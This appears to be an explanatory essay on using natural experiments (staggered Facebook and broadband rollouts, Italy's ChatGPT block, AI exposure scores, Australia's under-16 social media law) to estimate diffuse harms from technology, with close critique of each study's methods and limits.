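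The result depends heavily on the first group to get Facebook, in spring 2004, and the last, in autumn 2005, because they give the longest clean comparison between students with and without it. Leaving out the first group lowered the estimate from 0.085 to 0.059 SD (standard error 0.040), which was no longer statistically significant. Leaving out the last group also made the result non-significant.

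In reply to a draft, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin said that removing the first group could make the estimate too low. Those students were at higher risk of mental illness and had Facebook the longest, so the effect on them may have been larger. Eckles accepts this if the aim is to estimate the average effect at all colleges. But he would settle for a trustworthy estimate for any group of colleges, and the higher-risk group is the least likely to have followed a parallel path.

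Both points are reasonable, and the fall from 0.085 to 0.059 could easily be chance. The study also shows that the four groups didn't drift apart before Facebook arrived, which supports its findings. But Eckles points out that those earlier estimates are imprecise, so they could hide a difference in trends large enough to matter.

Comparing first-year and final-year students at the same college partly addresses this problem. Because the comparison is within one campus and semester, it doesn't require Harvard and a community college to follow parallel paths. It assumes instead that the gap between newer and older students would have stayed the same without Facebook. This comparison also suggests harm, but it misses any harm that falls equally on everyone at a college, so it loses much of the advantage of studying whole campuses.

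### When early adopters serve as controls

A less obvious problem is that the regression makes every possible comparison between groups whose access changed at different times, including those in which the "control" college already has the product. Suppose a product raises depression by two points in its first semester and four in its second, and nothing else changes. An early college gets it in the autumn, and a late college gets it in the spring. Between autumn and spring, depression rises by two points at the late college and also by two at the early college, where the effect grows from two points to four. Subtracting one rise from the other gives an effect of zero, although the product has harmed students at both colleges.

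Statisticians worked out the consequences of this only a few years before the Facebook study appeared. Braghieri and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with four newer methods that never use a college with Facebook as a control for one that has just got it. All four show the harm growing over the first semesters, while the older method shows a flat line after Facebook arrives, as expected from the example. In a comment below his post, Eckles quotes the economist Scott Cunningham as saying that researchers using only the older method in this semester-by-semester analysis wouldn't have detected an effect.

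If the harm did grow, the older method would understate it, so the headline figure of 0.085 SD, which comes from that method, may be too low. But a result that depends on the choice of method is less secure than one that appears under every method, and the newer methods still assume parallel trends.

### Facebook before the feed

The product has also changed. Eckles pointedly calls the early version "thefacebook", its name at the time. Students used it on computers, and it had profiles and lists of friends but no feed, general photo sharing, short video, stream of news or algorithm choosing posts. The study therefore can't show how these later features affect people.

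Braghieri and colleagues argue that the results are still relevant, because people still use social media to present flattering versions of their lives to people they know. They suspect the harm could be greater now, since a ranked feed on a phone might make comparison more constant. That is plausible, but teenagers now also spend time watching strangers online, which could make comparison worse or less personal.

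### Fast internet and young people's health

Broadband over telephone lines also reached different places at different times. In Italy, a town could get it only after a company had connected the town by optical fibre to one of the main exchanges. The companies had placed those exchanges long before the internet, and connecting a distant town cost more. By the end of 2000, 117 of about 8,100 towns had broadband, and by the end of 2005 about half did.

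Donati, Durante and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in the Net?*, used a town's distance from the nearest suitable exchange to predict when it would get broadband. They then tested whether hospitals saw more patients with mental disorders after the predicted arrival. This is an instrumental-variable estimate, like the one in the 2020 Facebook trial, but it uses distance instead of the random offer of money. It works if distance became related to mental health only because of broadband. In support of this, distance didn't predict mental disorders between 2001 and 2005 in towns that still had no broadband in 2005.

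Donati and colleagues found that broadband had no effect on diagnoses of mental illness for all ages combined. But diagnoses rose among people born between 1985 and 1995, who were children or teenagers when broadband spread. In the published version of the study, the increase was 0.08 standard deviations, with none among people born between 1974 and 1984. Self-harm and compulsory hospital admissions also rose, which better awareness of mental illness can't easily explain.

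The 0.08 SD is probably not comparable to the Facebook estimate, though the two are almost identical, because the working paper's data are patient counts by town. Its standard deviation therefore measures variation between towns rather than between people. The size of the effect is also uncertain. When the working paper used distance as an instrument, going from no coverage to full coverage raised the chance that a town had at least one young male patient with depression or anxiety in a given year by 37 percentage points. A plain regression gave 0.2 points. Donati and colleagues suggest that the estimates differ because richer towns probably got broadband earlier and had fewer disorders, and because towns whose access depended on distance may have reacted more strongly. Either could be true, but with a gap that wide, it is safer to rely on the direction of the effect than on its size.

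Spain's fibre network arrived later, when teenagers had smartphones and Instagram. Between 2007 and 2019 the country went from almost no fibre lines to 121 per 100 people, but the lines were spread unevenly, with 156 per 100 people in the province of Málaga and 62 in Lugo. Fernández Kranz (2025), in *El acceso a la banda ancha y la creciente brecha de género*, summarises a study he wrote with two colleagues. They used the number of lines companies had installed to predict how many people were using fibre. For each standard deviation of extra use (about seven lines per 100 people), hospital diagnoses of mental and behavioural disorders rose by 4.24% among girls aged 15 to 19. There was no significant effect on boys, or on adults aged 20 to 24. Girls with fibre also reported sleeping less and spending less time with family and friends, but did not report more online bullying.

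*High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health*, an earlier working paper by Arenas-Arroyo, Fernandez-Kranz and Nollenberger (2022), reported that the same increase in fibre use raised cases of self-harm and attempted suicide among girls aged 15 to 19 by 112.3%. The summary of the published study gives a figure of 13.5%. An increase of 13.5% would still be serious, but a fall of seven-eighths between versions is a reason to allow for a much wider margin of error than a single version suggests.

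The studies agree more about age than about sex. In Italy, broadband raised depression and anxiety among young men, with no clear effect on young women. In Spain, girls accounted for the whole increase. In Germany, *The effect of broadband Internet on the gender gap in mental health* (Golin, 2022), which also used features of the telephone network, found that broadband worsened the mental health of women, mainly those aged 17 to 30, but not of men. Older people may even benefit. *Does High-Speed Internet Access Affect the Mental Health of Older Adults?* (2025) estimates that the American broadband rollout reduced their symptoms of depression by 5.7%, apparently by reducing isolation. A national average over all ages could therefore show no change even if young people's mental health worsened, because older people's improved.

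### Fast internet and politics

Researchers have used rollouts to study politics too. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined maps of 3G, the first widely used fast mobile network, with surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Approval of the government fell as 3G reached a region, but only where the government didn't censor the internet. The fall was larger where the government censored newspapers and television. In Europe, governing parties lost votes, and among opposition parties only populist ones gained.

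This loss of trust may not be a harm. In regions with 3G, people's perceptions of corruption responded more to real scandals, such as the Panama Papers, so some of the lost trust was probably undeserved. A study that measured only trust couldn't show whether it fell because people had learned the truth or because they believed something false.

The main evidence on broadband and partisan hostility in the United States comes from *The Hostile Audience* (Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar, 2017). Some states' rules made it cheaper for companies to lay cables across public land, so broadband was more available there. The study used differences in these rules to predict access, and found that access increased partisans' hostility towards the other party. It estimated that hostility would have been roughly two percentage points higher if every state had had the lightest rules. Broadband also led partisans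 to read more partisan news. The estimate depends on the assumption that states with lighter rules didn't differ in other ways that affect hostility.

Braghieri and colleagues cite similar studies of individual platforms. More people joined protests as the Russian network VK spread, and other researchers have linked the spread of VK and Twitter to hate crimes.

### Which part of the internet?

An estimate of the effect of broadband covers everything people do with it, including social media, games, films, pornography, news, shopping and looking for work, and it also includes what a teenager's parents do online. Felton notes that a single estimate for social media averages over many platforms and ways of using them, weighted by how common each is. A broadband estimate averages over an even wider range of uses.

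Few Italians used social media for most of the period the Italian study covers, so Donati and colleagues conclude that other online activities can also harm young people. It would be a mistake to cite their result as evidence against Instagram. The Spanish study mostly compares fibre with the slower broadband that households already had, so it measures the effect of a faster connection. Neither study shows what would happen if a government kept teenagers off one kind of app and left the rest of the internet alone.

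### Why the method expires

All of these designs need a comparison group that doesn't have the technology yet. In the invented example, suppose College B gets the product in the autumn of 2005, and over the following year depression rises by three points at both colleges. The product might have become more harmful, or the economy might have got worse. The regression can't distinguish these explanations, because it assigns any change that both colleges share to the time effect $\delta_t$. Surveying more students, or more colleges that already have the product, wouldn't help.

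Facebook spread very quickly. The last group of colleges got access in autumn 2005, so Braghieri and colleagues could follow its effect for only two semesters after it opened at a college, unless their controls included colleges that already had it. Comparing newer and older students on the same campus let them follow the effect for up to five semesters. But from September 2005, college students could invite friends who were still in high school, so some students who started college in 2006 had already used Facebook, and the researchers had to leave them out.

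Felton warns that difference-in-differences is most believable for short-term effects, because the longer researchers follow two groups, the more chances there are for something else to make them diverge. By the early 2010s, when depression among American teenagers began to rise, every college had had access to Facebook for more than five years, so researchers no longer had campuses without it to compare with the rest.

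## Natural experiments with AI

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to most of the world at once in November 2022, so researchers had no comparison group like the colleges still waiting for Facebook. A few countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, had no official access, but they differ too much from the rest to show what would have happened without AI. Researchers have had to rely on smaller natural experiments, in which some people suddenly lost access to a model, one website added AI in some countries before others, or AI could do more of the work in some jobs than in others.

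### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Access returned in late April, and neighbouring countries had it throughout. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, measured the effect on programmers. They used data from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code that records the time of every action. They compared Italian users with Austrian, French and Spanish ones, more than 36,000 people in total. They looked at Monday to Thursday in the week before the block and the same days in the week after, stopping at Thursday because the next day was Good Friday.

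On an average day, 23.1% of users did some productive work on the site. After the block, the Italian share rose by 0.6 percentage points relative to the other countries (95% confidence interval about −0.9 to 2.1), so there was no detectable effect overall. Italians did become less likely to close "issues", the bug reports and requests attached to a project. Unexpectedly, people with newer accounts, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky treat as less experienced, became slightly more active (by 1.9 points, p < 0.1), and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that they couldn't recognise as faulty, or it may have been distracting them.

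The main finding of an earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), was that Italians released less software in the first two working days after the block and then quickly recovered. The block therefore appears to have briefly reduced Italy's output in the first version and to have helped beginners in the second. The later result on accepted changes survived a correction for testing many outcomes, but four days of data, split by experience and by type of work, are still weak evidence.

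The block was also incomplete. Use of the anonymous network Tor jumped in Italy, and so did Google searches for VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country. Claude and Google's Bard had launched a few weeks earlier and still worked, as did the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The study therefore estimates the effect of losing the easiest route to one chatbot, which is why Kreitmeir and Raschky regard their estimates as a lower bound.

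*Beyond Code* (2025) uses the same block but compares Italy with France and Portugal week by week, and includes the weeks after access returned. The later weeks help because a coincidental change in early April would be unlikely to reverse in late April. The paper acknowledges that GitHub's users in the three countries may still differ.

A national block is useful for studying diffuse harm because everyone's friends and colleagues lose the product at the same time. In principle, the comparison therefore includes spillover, which trials of individuals miss. But Italians had had ChatGPT for only four months when it was blocked, and the block lasted four weeks. Skills that people lose over years would hardly return in that time. Measuring whether Italians became less lonely would have required weekly surveys of them and of people in neighbouring countries, starting before anyone knew there would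 be a block.

### Outages and a withdrawn model

Outages happen far more often than national bans. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) counted faults in Microsoft's generative AI services and found that they rose to nearly ten times the earlier level after GPT-4's release in March 2023. It didn't measure what users did when the service failed, and such data would be hard to interpret. An outage usually hits all of a company's customers at once, so researchers would have to compare the same people at different hours. If heavy demand caused the failure, those hours were already unusual. Researchers might learn how people cope for an afternoon, or how quickly they open a rival's chatbot, but they would learn little about slower effects.

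A longer interruption came in 2026, after the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic disabled the models for everybody, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, so Americans could not serve as the comparison group they would have been if only foreign nationals had lost access. The government announced on 30 June that it was lifting the restrictions, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, and customers regained access on 1 July.

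There appears to be only one study of the withdrawal so far, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026). It again used GitHub, where code that Anthropic's programming tool helped write often carries the name of the model. The study followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days between its release and its withdrawal, and compared them with 8,908 who used an older model, Opus 4.8, and never used Fable 5. It measured the share of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that the project accepted within a week.

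Among the 297, the share of pull requests naming Fable 5 fell from 82.3% to 0.9% when the model was withdrawn, then rose to 26.9% in the two weeks after access returned. The acceptance rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

Hua wanted to know whether a model with better test scores gets more work done, and the results are reasonable evidence that it made little difference to these developers. They aren't evidence about AI in general, because about three-quarters of the group's pull requests during the withdrawal named Opus 4.8, a capable model that scored 11 points lower than Fable 5 on a standard coding test. Acceptance also had little room to rise, since about 93% of the group's pull requests were already being accepted within a week. In a sample that Hua checked, the person who had written the code made 95% of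 the decisions to accept it. Three days is also too short for anyone to become dependent on a model.

All three GitHub studies are about programmers mainly because programmers leave a public, time-stamped record of their work, and that record existed before the events being studied. Few of the outcomes that matter for diffuse harm have such a record.

### An AI writing tool on a petition site

A website that adds AI in some countries before others creates a small staggered rollout. Change.org, where people write and sign petitions, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada a "write with AI" tool on 2 October 2023. Australians got it eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) compares how petitions changed in the first three countries with how they changed in Australia. It leaves out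 the six months before October, when the company was testing versions of the tool on some users. The researchers registered most of the analysis in advance, but not the part on how alike the petitions were.

| What changed with access to the tool | Before | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 8 | +1.5 |
| Average similarity between two petitions (scale −1 to 1) | 0.24 | +0.06 |
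| Share with a comment within 30 days | about a third | −2.5 points (−6.4 to 1.3) |

Petitions became longer, more complicated and more alike, but they did not attract more support. Even so, independent raters scored the petitions that people wrote with access to the tool nearly one standard deviation higher on both writing quality and persuasiveness.

Corpus and colleagues suggest that the tool polished the prose without improving the substance, that readers suspected a machine, or that people who hadn't really written their petition put less effort into promoting it, but they can't tell which. Petitions may also compete for a limited supply of signers, so a more polished one gains little when most others are more polished too. This fits the finding that better-written petitions tended to do better before the tool arrived, and that the link weakened or reversed afterwards. If petitions do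 compete this way, a trial that gave the tool to a single petitioner would find a benefit that disappears once everybody has it.

The researchers also followed people who wrote two petitions, and they seem to read too much into the results. Writers who gained the tool between the two had 25% lower odds of getting a comment on the second. But the odds fell by 34% for writers who had the tool both times, so gaining access can't be the main reason that second petitions do worse.

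The increase in similarity is an example of an effect that no one can see in any single case. Each petition may be better than what its writer would otherwise have written, while the collection becomes more monotonous.

This design, however, measures only the effect of a built-in tool in a world that already had chatbots. Australians could use ChatGPT throughout, and some did. Corpus and colleagues expect such use to have been similar in all four countries, and their estimates of AI-written text before the launch support this. The comparison therefore leaves out any effect ChatGPT had already had on petitions everywhere.

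### Scoring jobs by how much AI could do

Most of the research on AI and employment compares occupations. The economist Tyna Eloundou and colleagues devised the usual score, which starts from a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, half if the model would need extra software to do so, and zero otherwise. The occupation's score is the average. A job with ten equally weighted tasks, of which four count fully, four count half and two count for nothing, would score 0.6. Researchers rank occupations by score and divide them into fifths. The score describes what a model could do but doesn't record whether anybody in the job uses AI, and the most common version relies on GPT-4's ratings of the tasks.

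Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen applied these scores to records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and published their first results in August 2025. Their 2026 update, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, runs to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). That gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses.

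The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, since departures did not rise. It is concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude and largely absent where they use it to help with their own work, a pattern few rival explanations would predict.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present all this as description and say explicitly that it isn't an estimate of AI's causal effect.

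### Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, which sells AI, make the best-known case against AI as the cause of the fall in young employment in *Looking for the Ladder*. They found that job adverts in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US Federal Reserve began its sharpest rise in interest rates in forty years and more than six months before ChatGPT existed. Many exposed jobs are in technology, finance and professional services, which they regard as especially sensitive to borrowing costs. Almost half of the fall in young employment among software engineers and customer service staff had happened by June 2023, before most firms could have reorganised around a chatbot.

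A general hiring freeze would look as if it targeted young workers, even if it applied equally to every age. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and hires and dismisses nobody for a year, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the 22–25 group. No new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them as their oldest members leave.

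In reply, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) pointed out in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that exposed occupations are, if anything, less sensitive to interest rates than average, because the most sensitive jobs are in fields like construction. They conceded part of the point about timing. After they accounted for firm-wide changes, the fall among young exposed workers became significant only in 2024, so something other than AI probably explains at least some of the earlier decline. In their August update, they added that the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and then fell. The reply is fairly strong, although their measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from before 2020 and isn't specific to young workers.

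The pandemic is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Exposed jobs, many of which people could do from home, boomed in 2020. By the middle of that year, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs had gained about 13 points on the least exposed fifth, and by November 2022 it had lost them again. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rightly argue that if the boom had merely been unwinding, the decline would have stopped there, but the most exposed fifth has since fallen another 17 points behind. However, the decline didn't speed up when ChatGPT arrived. Losing 13 points in about two and a half years and 17 points in a little over three and a half both come to roughly five points a year. A new cause may have taken over just as the old one faded, or a single cause may have been at work since 2020.

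The table gives their estimates of the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Data and adjustment | Gap |
|---|---|
| Payroll, November 2022 to June 2026 | −18 points |
| Adjusted for interest-rate sensitivity | −18 points |
| Adjusted for working from home | −15 points |
| Adjusted for the share of graduates in the job | −9 points |
| Payroll, 2022 to 2024 | −13 points |
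| National household survey, 2022 to 2024 | −2 points (−5.5 to 1.1) |

Adjusting for graduates halves the estimate, but it is unclear whether researchers should adjust. They should if the pandemic damaged the education of recent graduates. If AI replaces the knowledge that universities teach, however, adjusting hides part of AI's effect, much as adjusting for a teenager's relationship with her parents might hide part of the harm from social media.

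The last two rows are more worrying. The payroll data and the national survey agree closely for professional, information and financial services, but the survey doesn't show the same pattern in other industries. Young people may have moved to employers that don't use ADP, and changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey may also explain part of the difference.

### Public records and Danish firms

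Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public American data. They compared the employment of young workers in exposed jobs with that of young workers in other jobs, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. By this relative measure, employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell by about 16% in employers' records up to the end of 2025, and by about 12% in a household survey up to September 2026. In the household survey, however, the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed, so the relative fall came from changes in the comparison groups. When they gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the household figure shrank to 2%, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

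They then repeated the calculation on employers' records for the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions and their aftermaths. They found relative falls of about 15% and 18%, which generative AI could not have caused. Unlike in the recent episode, older workers in exposed jobs lost ground too. Meng and Chen conclude that young people probably have less access to these jobs than before, but that aggregate data aren't enough to attribute this to AI.

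Exposure scores only show where AI could matter. To find out where firms had adopted it, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard worked with Denmark's statistics office. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026), a revision of their 2025 paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to monthly records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots fared no differently from similar workers who didn't, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Early-career employment in exposed occupations did fall in Denmark, as it had in the payroll data, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

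This is the best evidence against the claim that firms had replaced young workers with chatbots by 2024, but it has limits. The records end in December 2024, when the American decline had only just become clear under the strictest controls, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. Two per cent of earnings is about a week's pay a year, which would be a large loss if everyone suffered it. Even in the workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work.

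### The missing baseline

Suppose that without AI, youth employment would have changed by $B$ everywhere. AI then changes it by $C$ in every job and by a further $D$ in the more exposed ones. Researchers observe

$$\text{more exposed: } B + C + D \qquad\qquad \text{less exposed: } B + C$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves $D$. The comparison is meant to remove $B$, but it also removes $C$. If AI cut youth employment by 10% in exposed jobs and by 8% in all the others, perhaps because firms everywhere postponed hiring until they knew what AI could do, the estimated effect would be only two percentage points. Researchers can't separate $B$ from $C$ using these two changes alone. They would also need a baseline group that AI hadn't reached.

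The measure that Meng and Chen use is stricter still:

$$R_t = \left[\log E^{Y}_{X,t} - \log E^{Y}_{N,t}\right] - \left[\log E^{O}_{X,t} - \log E^{O}_{N,t}\right]$$

Here $E$ is employment at time $t$, $Y$ and $O$ stand for young and older workers, and $X$ and $N$ for exposed and other jobs. If AI hurts young people equally in all jobs, the first bracket doesn't change. If it hurts young and older workers equally in exposed jobs, both brackets fall by the same amount and cancel. $R_t$ picks up only a loss that falls especially heavily on young workers in exposed jobs. This makes it good at excluding other explanations, but it misses harm spread across the workforce.

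The gap can also exaggerate job losses. In November 2022, about 57 in every 100 young workers in the payroll data were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Suppose AI led five of them to take less exposed jobs instead and put nobody out of work. Exposed employment would fall from 57 to 52 and other employment would rise from 43 to 48. Exposed employment would then be 18% lower than if it had kept pace with other employment, close to the published 19%, although total employment hadn't changed. The real figures aren't quite like this, since young employment in the sample fell by about 2% while every older group grew. But some of the 10% growth in less exposed jobs may come from people who couldn't get exposed ones.

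Studies that compare groups by their exposure to AI also miss effects that reach the less exposed group. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses in which students can easily hand work to a chatbot with courses in which they can't, before and after the autumn of 2022. If students now read less for every course, the comparison won't show it. In Denmark, a firm that hired fewer juniors because it expected AI to improve, but didn't yet promote chatbots, would count as a non-adopter and hide the effect.

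For many diffuse harms, $C$ may be most of the total, because these harms also reach people who have never used a chatbot, and no score separates the people AI affects from those it doesn't.

The alternative is to forecast $B$. Corpus and colleagues did this for the number of people writing petitions, because trends in Australia and the other countries had differed even before the tool arrived. They used the earlier data to predict the number without the tool. The actual number was 354 below the forecast, with an interval from 2,167 below to 1,263 above. A forecast of youth employment without AI would have to start from the pandemic and allow for the steepest rise in interest rates in four decades, and its margin of error could easily be larger than the effect in dispute.

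## Age limits and phone bans as group-wide tests

A law that covers a whole age group changes what a teenager's friends do as well as what she does, which a trial of scattered volunteers cannot do. The main case so far is Australia, where since 10 December 2025 ten platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalties, and children can still watch whatever a platform shows to people who aren't logged in.

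### What a rule for everyone could show

The invented product described earlier raises each user's distress by 0.05 SD and everyone's by 0.20 SD times the share of their peers who use it. If a law cut that share from 90% to 80%, average distress would fall by 0.005 SD because some people stopped using the product and by 0.020 SD because everyone had fewer peers on it, for a total of 0.025 SD. Dividing by the ten-point fall in use gives 0.25 SD, the harm of going from no use to universal use. A trial of individual quitting would find only 0.05 SD, so even a partial ban could, in principle, reveal the peer effect that such a trial misses.

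This division works only if the peer effect shrinks in proportion to use. If friends start meeting in person only once most of them have left the apps, a ten-point fall in use would change nothing for the group, and the division would give 0.05 SD. A partly effective ban would then be much like a trial of individuals.

Australia applied its age limit nationwide on one day, which left no Australian children of the same age outside the rule to serve as a comparison group. Researchers can only compare under-16s with older teenagers, with themselves a few months earlier, or with children abroad. Older teenagers share classrooms and group chats with the children the law covers, so the law may affect them too. The same children a few months later are older and at a different point in the school year. Children abroad were already following different trends before the law took effect.

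### The official evaluation

The eSafety Commissioner, the regulator that enforces the law, is also evaluating it, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its main academic partner. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) sets out the design, and the team has published a study protocol, *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*. The academics have the right to publish whatever they find.

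In November and December 2025, around the time the law took effect, the evaluators surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with one parent. They surveyed about 1,000 of the pairs again after three months and planned to survey the whole group at six, 12 and 24 months, ending in late 2027. For children who agree, they add phone-tracking data, national school test results, and records of medical care and prescriptions.

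This baseline is far better than any for smartphones or ChatGPT, but the sample will shrink quickly. eSafety expects about half the participants to drop out at each survey, leaving 450 to 560 pairs in the last one. About 45% of the original children were 14 or older and will have turned 16 by then. If children of all ages drop out at the same rate, the last survey will include only about 250 to 300 children who are still under the age limit.

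The more objective measures cover fewer children still. Of 3,036 children eligible for phone tracking, 940 agreed (with a parent's consent), 318 installed the app and 127 were still active at the end of May 2026. To protect privacy, the tracker records apps but not web browsing, so it misses one of the easiest ways to use a platform without an account. Families completed the paperwork to link school results for 443 children and health records for 283.

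Because there is no unexposed group, the evaluators plan to compare children who comply with the law with children who don't. This comparison has the same weakness as ordinary surveys, because children with stricter parents or less interest in social media are more likely to comply. It would also be imprecise. If half of 500 remaining children had given up their accounts, a simple comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations or more. eSafety accepts that the evaluation will give stronger evidence that the law contributed to changes than that it caused them.

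### After three months

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) covers 803 children who were still under 16 at the three-month survey in March and April 2026.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging apps at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
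| Played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Thought most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Used social media without the parent knowing (share of users) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The share of children with accounts fell by about ten percentage points, but the share using the platforms fell by less than half as much. About 13% of the children went from having an account to having none. Most of them kept using the restricted platforms without one, and only 3% of the sample had both lost their accounts and stopped using the platforms. On YouTube, the share of children with an account fell from 33.2% to 23.3%, while the share using it fell from 78.0% to 73.6%. The drop in use wasn't statistically significant. Children also reported using social media as often as before.

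Some of the reported fall in account holding may be because fewer children admit to having accounts. The children were answering a government regulator's questions about something the law now discourages, and a parent may have been in the room. A growing number of parents don't know that their child uses social media, which is consistent with this explanation, though eSafety suggests that some parents may simply assume the law has worked.

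Sleep, self-esteem and time with friends didn't change detectably, and 65.4% of children reported no impact from the law. Far fewer reported a negative impact (19.9%) than had expected one (43.8%).

Average distress on a standard six-question scale fell from 11.4 to 10.0, which eSafety describes as stable. In a sample of nearly 800 children, a 1.4-point fall on a scale with a 24-point range would normally be well beyond chance. Even if the fall is real, it is weak evidence about the law, because the first survey ran from the end of the Australian school year into the summer holidays and the second took place months into the next school year. Scores on a separate wellbeing scale got very slightly worse.

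Changes in what families believe about one another may matter more in the long run. Fewer children thought that those without social media were missing out (36.3%, down from 43.3%), and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allow (17.3%, down from 22.6%). Bursztyn and colleagues found that fear of missing out keeps students on apps they would prefer did not exist. But months of publicity could have changed these beliefs even if no child had lost an account.

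### The comparison at age 16

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study that the BMJ published in June. The researchers recruited 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the law started and questioned 408 of them again about three months after it did.

The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. A teenager two months short of 16 is much like one who turned 16 two months ago, except that the law covers only the younger one. If the law works, social media use should jump at exactly 16. They fitted one line to the younger teenagers' use and another to the older ones', giving more weight to those closest to the cut-off, and measured the gap between the two lines at 16.

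The comparison depends mainly on teenagers near their sixteenth birthday. For daily use, it included 49 people below the cut-off and 38 above, all within about 225 days of it. The estimated gap was about five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to +83, which includes nearly every result the study could have produced. The researchers had planned for a gap of 45 points, and they say the study was underpowered.

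Sixteen is also an awkward cut-off because around that age Australians reach the age of consent in most states, can start learning to drive, and sometimes leave school. Barnes and colleagues found that socioeconomic status also jumped at the cut-off, so the groups on either side of it may not be similar enough for the design to work.

A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but the comparison would still miss effects shared by teenagers just under and just over 16, who are friends with each other. If the law got a whole class to meet in the park instead of on Snapchat, the 16-year-olds would be in the park too, and the gap at the cut-off would not reflect the change. The design therefore estimates something close to the individual effect, even though the law applies to a whole age group.

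The simple before-and-after figures point to an effect more strongly than the formal test does. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 or over. Difference-in-differences on the unrounded numbers gives a fall of about 17 points in the younger group relative to the older group. That estimate is fragile because half of it comes from the rise among 100 older teenagers, some of whom had just turned 16 and could now legally open accounts.

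### Why the two studies seem to disagree

eSafety reported that account holding had fallen by ten percentage points, while Barnes and colleagues reported in the BMJ that more than 85% of under-16s were still using the restricted platforms. Both findings can be true, because a child can lose an account and keep watching. Both studies also measured use. eSafety found that 81.5% of children aged 10 to 15 still used the platforms, and Barnes and colleagues found 86% at ages 12 to 13 and 89% at ages 14 to 15. The BMJ sample was older, two-thirds of it lived in New South Wales, and the researchers recruited it partly through social media adverts.

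The BMJ percentages probably understate continued use because the denominator includes participants who dropped out. Among those who answered the second survey, the shares were about 92% and 97%, compared with 95% and 98% before the law.

The two studies reached different statistical results mainly because they made different comparisons. eSafety's official survey compared about 800 children with themselves a few months earlier, which is enough to detect a fall of four points. The BMJ study by Barnes and colleagues compared 49 teenagers with 38 others. A small real fall in use would be statistically significant in the official survey but undetectable in the BMJ study.

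Both teams attribute the small effect to weak enforcement. Among children who still had an account, half said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18.2% said the platform's check had got their age wrong. Only 7.4% had used a VPN.

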